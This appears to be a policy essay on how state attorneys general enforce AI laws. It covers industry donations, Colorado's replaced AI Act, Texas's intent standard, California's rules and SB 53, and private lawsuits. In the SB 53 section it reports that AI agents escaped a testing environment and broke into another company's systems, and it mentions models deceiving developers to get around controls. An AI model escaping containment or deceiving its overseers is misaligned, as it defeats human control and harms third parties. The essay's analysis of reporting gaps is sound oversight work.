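Each party has an association that raises money to elect its attorneys general. Unlike most candidates, these associations can accept unlimited corporate contributions. The Republican Attorneys General Association reported raising $29.3 million in 2025 (*RAGA Announces Record Breaking 2025 Fundraising Numbers*, 2026), and the Democratic Attorneys General Association reported raising $28 million (*DAGA Raised $28 Million in 2025*, 2026).

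Technology companies that develop AI gave the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations more than $2 million between the start of 2025 and July 2026, more than half of it in the last few months, according to Moore (2026), *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*. In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave each association $250,000, Meta $200,000 and Amazon $125,000. OpenAI has given the Democratic association $200,000 and the Republican one $75,000. In May, Anthropic gave the Republican association $250,000, and Elon Musk's xAI gave the Democratic one $25,000. At the time, xAI was suing California's Democratic AG over a transparency law, and he was investigating sexual deepfakes made by its chatbot.

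A company that gives the same amount to both parties probably cares more about being on good terms with the winner than about who wins. The sums are a small part of what the associations raise, and smaller than what law firms can earn from the states, some of which have hired donor firms on contingency fees. OpenAI's gifts did not prevent AGs of both parties from suing, though it is too early to know whether they will affect the settlements.

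Far more AI money has gone to races for Congress, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that AI-focused committees had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races by August 2026. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, has received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It wants a national framework that would override state AI laws. Public First Action, which supports safety rules, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to *What AI companies want*. That includes $20 million from Anthropic for public education, so some of the money for stricter rules also comes from a company they would cover.

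The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores, a New York legislator who lost his primary, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a safety law that the state's attorney general will enforce from January. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election.

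Meta committed $65 million to two groups, one focused on California, that back state candidates it considers supportive. State legislators decide what an AG may enforce and often how much money the office gets, so a company can weaken enforcement without approaching the AG.

A company that wants to avoid state enforcement would have to persuade nearly every state attorney general, but a single federal statute could take enforcement power from all of them at once, so the company can spend money on influencing Congress instead.

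### Publicity and party

AGs also have political reasons to bring cases they shouldn't. Voters elect the AG in 43 states, and the job often leads to higher office. Ten current governors moved up directly from it, and at least six AGs ran for governor in 2026, according to The Durango Herald. An ambitious AG can gain more from suing an unpopular technology company than from keeping a donor happy.

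This ambition limits capture, and it probably helps explain why AI companies' donations have bought them so little protection. But it works best for harms that make news. A parent whose child was hurt by a chatbot can speak at a press conference. A job applicant who may have been rejected because of a biased score has much less to tell the public, so neither donors nor voters give an AG a strong reason to investigate the software.

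Party affects which states join a case. Seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 have Republican AGs. If half of all AGs were Republicans and party played no role, at least seven of eight would belong to the same party only about 7% of the time. The states also sued less than a month before the midterm elections, which invites suspicion of political motives. But the pattern may reflect only whom the organizers called first. New York's Democratic AG had led her own investigation of OpenAI since June, so AGs of both parties were pursuing the company, though by different methods.

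Other actions on AI have been bipartisan, including the filing by 40 AGs in Character.AI's bankruptcy. In September, 26 AGs from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI and preserve states' ability to oversee it, citing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026)). Bipartisan support makes a case less likely to be a political stunt, but it does not strengthen the evidence.

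The parties divide more clearly on other subjects. Republican AGs have pursued the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, accusing them of promoting environmental and diversity goals (Orrick (2025)). Democratic AGs have done most of the visible work on algorithmic discrimination. New Jersey adopted rules in the winter of 2025-26 that name automated decision tools as a possible source of disparate impact. The offices that have issued guidance on algorithmic bias or settled with a lender over it, such as those in California, Oregon and Massachusetts, are also led by Democrats.

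If each of the 50 state AGs has a 10% chance of acting on a given harm, the chance that all of them ignore it is about 0.5%. If only half would consider a discrimination case, that chance rises to about 7%, even if they decide independently. One willing state may still be enough when a vendor sells the same hiring tool everywhere, because the vendor may prefer to fix it for all its customers. If a local employer built the tool and its state's AG rejects disparate impact claims, the applicants will need a city agency or a private lawyer.

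## Writing rules that a generalist office can check

The wording of a statute determines what an attorney general's office has to prove about a biased hiring tool, though it cannot make the office care about the problem. Some laws require the office to show only that a company never sent a required letter, while others require it to show what a careful company would have done or what the company's managers intended.

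### Four kinds of duty

Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. A state could make the employer tell applicants about the software or let them opt out of it. It could make the employer keep records and hand them over on demand. It could require reasonable care to prevent discrimination, or forbid the employer only to discriminate on purpose. These duties make very different demands on an enforcer:

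| Duty | What the office must establish | Who can usually do it | How a harmful tool can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice or an opt-out | The notice was missing, late or false, or the opt-out failed | An investigator with a test account | The employer sends the notice and keeps the tool |
| Keep and hand over records | The records are missing or incomplete | A lawyer with a civil investigative demand (CID) | Nobody analyzes the records |
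| Take reasonable care | The risk was foreseeable and the employer did too little about it | A lawyer with a data scientist and an expert witness | The office cannot afford to prove it |
| Avoid intentional misuse | The employer meant to do harm | A lawyer who can read internal messages | The harm was careless |

Many state privacy laws already contain the first kind of duty. They give people rights over "profiling", roughly the use of automated processing to judge a person. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, a law firm's commentary, argues that attorneys general can use these rights to challenge automated decisions without litigating how a model works. It predicts that early cases will concern poor notices, broken opt-outs, sham appeals and biased outcomes. The argument holds for all of these but biased outcomes, which an office still has to prove with data.

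### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried the third kind. Its 2024 AI Act required developers of high-risk systems and the businesses that deploy them to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the act presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it completed a list of tasks. The tasks included an impact assessment, a yearly review of each system for discrimination, notices to consumers, a chance to appeal, and a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

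Under Colorado's AI Act, a company's paperwork would have been easy to check. A lawyer could have established with one letter that a lender had skipped its impact assessment. Violations carried penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to NAAG's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

A lender that did all the paperwork and still approved Black applicants at 0.7 times the rate for white applicants would have been much harder to sue. The attorney general would have had to show a lack of reasonable care, as IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* explains. That means proving that the risk was foreseeable and that a careful lender would have tested more or dropped a variable. There is no settled standard for how much testing is enough, so each side would have hired an expert to propose one.

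The most useful part of the act for an office that waits for complaints was probably the yearly review combined with the 90-day report. Together they would have made companies look for group-level harm and send the enforcer what they found. A company could have designed a review too weak to find anything, but the office could at least have asked to see it.

Legislators gave the office no money for any of this. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) assumed that the Department of Law could handle the complaints and disclosures within its existing budget. The state's courts estimated that complying with the act would require $673,957 and 7.6 positions in the first year, but the fiscal analysts read the act more narrowly and left that estimate out.

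### The law that replaced it

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Legislators delayed it to June 30, 2026, and on May 14 of that year Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The bill had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*.

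Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. A business must tell people that it uses such a tool, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what role the tool played. It must also tell the person how to find out the tool's name and the kinds of data it used, how to correct wrong data, and how to ask for a human review.

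An investigator could test much of this by applying for a job, waiting for the rejection and counting 30 days. An employer that rejected 500 people without sending the explanation could face a penalty of up to $10 million, at $20,000 each.

The letters should also bring in more complaints. In the earlier example of 10,000 wrongly rejected applicants, 30% learned about the software and 15 complained. If all 10,000 had learned about it and nothing else changed, 50 would have complained, and the office still would not have heard from the other 9,950.

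An office can also check whether a business meets its duty to offer human review, though less easily. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and may not default to the software's output. A lawyer cannot observe a reviewer's reasoning directly but can ask how often reviewers changed the result. If they reconsidered 2,000 rejections and reversed none, the office would have good reason to question them under oath. However, the business owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives it a way to avoid the duty.

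The main loss is that nobody has to look for discrimination anymore. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 satisfies the new law if its letters are correct and on time. Colorado's anti-discrimination law still applies, and following the new law is no defense to a discrimination claim. When a developer and a deployer are both at fault, the new law also voids contract terms that make one pay for the other's discrimination. But the attorney general would have to find and prove the discrimination without the reviews and reports that the 2024 act required.

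The record-keeping duty fills only part of this gap. For three years, companies must keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the act. These include notices, version numbers and logs of software changes, but do not clearly include the table of applicants, scores and outcomes that an office would need for a disparate impact claim. Massachusetts obtained such a table from the student lender Earnest through a settlement.

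A separate Colorado law from that spring requires chatbot operators to send the attorney general a yearly report, which can include any metrics the office decides it needs to judge their safeguards, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Families can often see harm from chatbots for themselves. The state will receive no such regular data on harm from automated decisions, which applicants cannot see.

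### When Colorado could start enforcing

In xAI's suit over the 2024 act, a federal magistrate judge's *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) barred the attorney general in April from enforcing the act or any replacement passed in the same session. Both sides had agreed to this. The order covers investigations as well as lawsuits. It applies to any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI can file until 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

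If the attorney general adopts the rules on December 18, 2026, xAI could wait until January 15 to file. If the court then ruled for the state on April 30, the state could never penalize violations up to May 14, a period covering the first four and a half months of decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also reads the order as protecting those violations from both penalties and investigation.

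The attorney general would also have to wait before suing. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that the office considers fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If the office sent its first notice on May 17, it could not sue until mid-July. A cure period suits an office with few staff because a letter costs much less than a lawsuit. But a company can ignore the law until the letter arrives, then fix the violation and pay nothing, even to the people it rejected in the meantime.

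Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies failed to use them. Those figures would include enforcement activity that outside counts leave out.

The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) budgets $46,190 for the Department of Law, enough for a 40-percent-time lawyer to write the rules over one year. It budgets nothing for enforcement after that and assumes that companies will comply.

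Colorado's rules will decide how hard its law is to enforce. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) published a draft in August with two competing tests for whether a tool is covered. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, expects the choice to determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. The October version contains a presumption about material influence. A presumption would help a generalist office considerably, because the employer knows how its recruiters use a score and would have to prove that the score did not matter.

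Industry wants that presumption narrowed and the transition lengthened, and was not satisfied when the attorney general's office promised instead to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026), objects that such a promise binds nobody in future. That is a fair point, especially as the current attorney general's last term ends in January. EPIC, by contrast, told the same hearing that the draft would let businesses avoid responsibility for harm. The promise should concern EPIC too, because the new law does not require proof of intent, and an office that pursues only intentional violations would be enforcing it as if it did.

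### Texas and the proof of intent

Texas legislators considered a bill much like Colorado's 2024 act, then passed a narrower one that focuses on intent. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The act also forbids systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime.

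An office doesn't need an engineer to prove intent, but it does need a message in which someone admits the purpose. Such messages are rare because most biased tools come from careless choices of data. Even proof that a vendor knew about the harm may not be enough. Suppose a vendor's own test shows an impact ratio of 0.6 for women and the vendor sells the tool anyway. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose under the Constitution means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts borrow that standard, the vendor would win. A lender like Earnest probably would too, since nothing in the Massachusetts settlement suggests that it used a college's default rate in order to reject Black applicants.

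The intent requirement weakens the chatbot rule too. A chatbot may encourage a suicidal teenager because its developer trained it to agree with users, even though no one intended to promote self-harm. Texas would do better to sue such a developer for deception, as it sued Pieces over its error rates.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which gives the office some useful tools. The office must run an online complaint form, and a complaint through the form allows it to issue a CID. The statute lists what the demand may ask for:

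- the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
- the type of data used to train it, the categories of data it takes in, and what it produces
- the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, and its known limitations
- how the company monitors it after release and protects users
- any other documents the office reasonably needs to investigate

A lawyer with no AI experience could copy this list into a letter and get a usable first answer. But several items require only a "high-level description", and a company that never compared men's and women's results has no metric to report. An office would need the last item to get the records of individual decisions.

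The company then has 60 days to cure a violation and must describe in writing what it changed. If it fails, it owes $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. A violation that the company cannot cure costs $80,000 to $200,000. These penalties are large for a case in which the company would have to supply the evidence against itself.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy rules, which took effect on January 1, 2026, mix the first two kinds of duty. Alston & Bird describes deadlines that run to 2030. A business must write a risk assessment before it starts using an automated tool for significant decisions, or by the end of 2027 if the tool is already in use. Businesses must send the first summaries of these assessments to CalPrivacy by April 1, 2028, and must produce the full document within 30 days if the agency or the attorney general asks.

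The duties toward individuals begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's. According to Zweifel-Keegan's comparison, California requires a fuller notice before the business uses the tool, including what happens to people who opt out, while Colorado requires most of the detail only after a decision has gone against someone. California also requires the business to let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

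An enforcer can easily check a notice or spot a missing risk assessment, but it is harder to tell whether California's rules cover the business at all. They apply only if the business meets the privacy law's thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only if the tool "substantially replaces" human decisions. A tool does not meet that test if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to decide otherwise. New York City's hiring law has a similar gap, which is one reason an outsider there cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

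An investigator can still make progress with ordinary records. If a recruiter went through 600 applications in two hours, the software's log will probably show that each took an average of 12 seconds. That is reason to doubt that the recruiter weighed other information, even for an investigator who doesn't understand the model.

Under one exception, an employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To find a violation, the office may therefore have to decide whether the tool is accurate and fair, a technical question that the rule otherwise avoids. It should start by demanding the tests the employer relied on, since an employer that claims the exception without any tests is in a weak position.

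### A hard case: California's frontier AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes generalists responsible for policing the most complicated AI systems. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

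A lawyer can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether its engineers follow it is much harder. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, so the office could build a deception case from internal documents.

The incident reports depend on a definition, and the company applies it first. Four kinds of event count as critical:

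- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behavior
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

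In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in did not trigger a mandatory report because the definition centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. No one is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The third category does not cover a loss of control that injures nobody.

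The public therefore depended on an investigation whose terms OpenAI had accepted. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers spent six days at its offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let the company redact any nonpublic information. The state could have learned more by demanding documents, but the reporting rule did not prompt it to.

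A generalist office could more easily check a rule triggered by a simple fact. For example, the state could require a report whenever a developer's model gains access to another party's computers without permission. The victim would often know about the break-in too, so the office could compare the victim's account with the company's. Data breach laws work similarly, because the duty to notify usually depends on who obtained which records, which a lawyer can establish. The drawback is that someone would have to read many reports of trivial events.

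SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, through whom enforcers learned what Meta knew about teenagers. A developer may not punish an employee who works on the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

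These protections leave out most of a company's staff. An engineer outside the safety teams who reported the Hugging Face break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected crimes and other violations. That law might well apply, since breaking into computers is a crime, but an engineer deciding whether to risk a job would want more certainty.

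Outsiders cannot easily tell whether California has begun to enforce SB 53. The state is not among the nine suing OpenAI, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The law's first annual anonymized summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due starting in January 2027.

### Easy checks and real harm

New York City's consumer department rarely checked the audits required by the city's hiring law, and even an employer that complied could keep a badly biased tool. The same is true of employers that comply with Colorado's replacement law. Its supporters can answer that a modest duty protects more people when it is enforced than an ambitious duty that never is.

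Even an unenforced duty can affect companies, because they respond to risk as well as to lawsuits. Suppose a vendor could fix a biased tool for $200,000, and a successful case against it would cost $5 million. If the vendor sees a 2% chance of such a case, its expected loss is $100,000 and it has no financial reason to fix the tool. At 5%, the expected loss is $250,000, which is more than the cost of the fix. A duty aimed at the harm can work even if the state brings few cases, as long as companies believe the state could prove one. Nobody knows what vendors would have believed about Colorado's 2024 act, because it never took effect.

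A notice duty instead gives the vendor's customers a reason to send letters. It affects the 2% and the 5% only through the few extra people who complain.

The most promising compromise is to require companies to produce the evidence that a harm case needs, in a form that a generalist can read. For example, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, as Congress later expanded it, requires most lenders to report the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision for each application. Anyone with a spreadsheet can compare denial rates between groups. A gap does not prove discrimination, partly because the public data leave out credit scores, but it can help an office decide which lenders to look into.

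A hiring law could require the same of large employers that use ranking software. It could also require an explanation from any employer whose impact ratio falls below 0.8 when each group has at least, say, 400 applicants. Employers would fight the law because the reports could help rejected applicants sue. Missing answers about race and sex would distort the ratios, as they did in New York. Such a law would also be more likely to face federal preemption than a notice rule. Still, the office would know which employers to investigate, and it would need a data scientist only for those that could not explain their ratios.

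### Private lawsuits

A legislature can also let the people affected sue. Illinois did so in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects a fingerprint or face scan. Anyone whose data a company takes without consent can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people don't need to show any further injury to sue.

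Texas passed a similar law a year later but left enforcement to the attorney general, so the two states make a rough natural experiment. Facebook users sued under the Illinois law in 2015 over the company's face-recognition feature, and the company settled for $650 million. The judge who approved the deal in 2021 expected about 1.6 million people to receive at least $345 each. Texas filed its first case under its law in 2022, 13 years after passing it, over the same feature, and secured $1.4 billion in 2024. The private suit came seven years earlier and won payments for users, but the state won more than twice as much.

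The Illinois law also shows how private enforcement can overshoot. Many suits concerned employees who knew they were clocking in with a fingerprint. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. Legislators amended the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once. At $1,000 each, the same workers could claim about $9.5 million.

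This duty was the easiest kind to enforce. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to prove that a consent form did not exist, not that face recognition made mistakes or worked worse on some people than on others. The fixed sum per person made it worth suing on behalf of thousands of people at once. Without it, lawyers working for a share of the award would probably take cases of severe injury and leave smaller harms alone. New chatbot laws in Washington and Oregon, in force from January 1, 2027, let people sue for actual damages, according to Alston & Bird. Oregon's law also offers $1,000 per violation, which may make smaller harms worth suing over.

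Private suits can sometimes also address group-level harm. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its hiring tools had rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Mobley was able to suspect the software without an audit or notice because he kept encountering the same vendor at different employers. Someone who applied for two or three jobs would not have seen that pattern.
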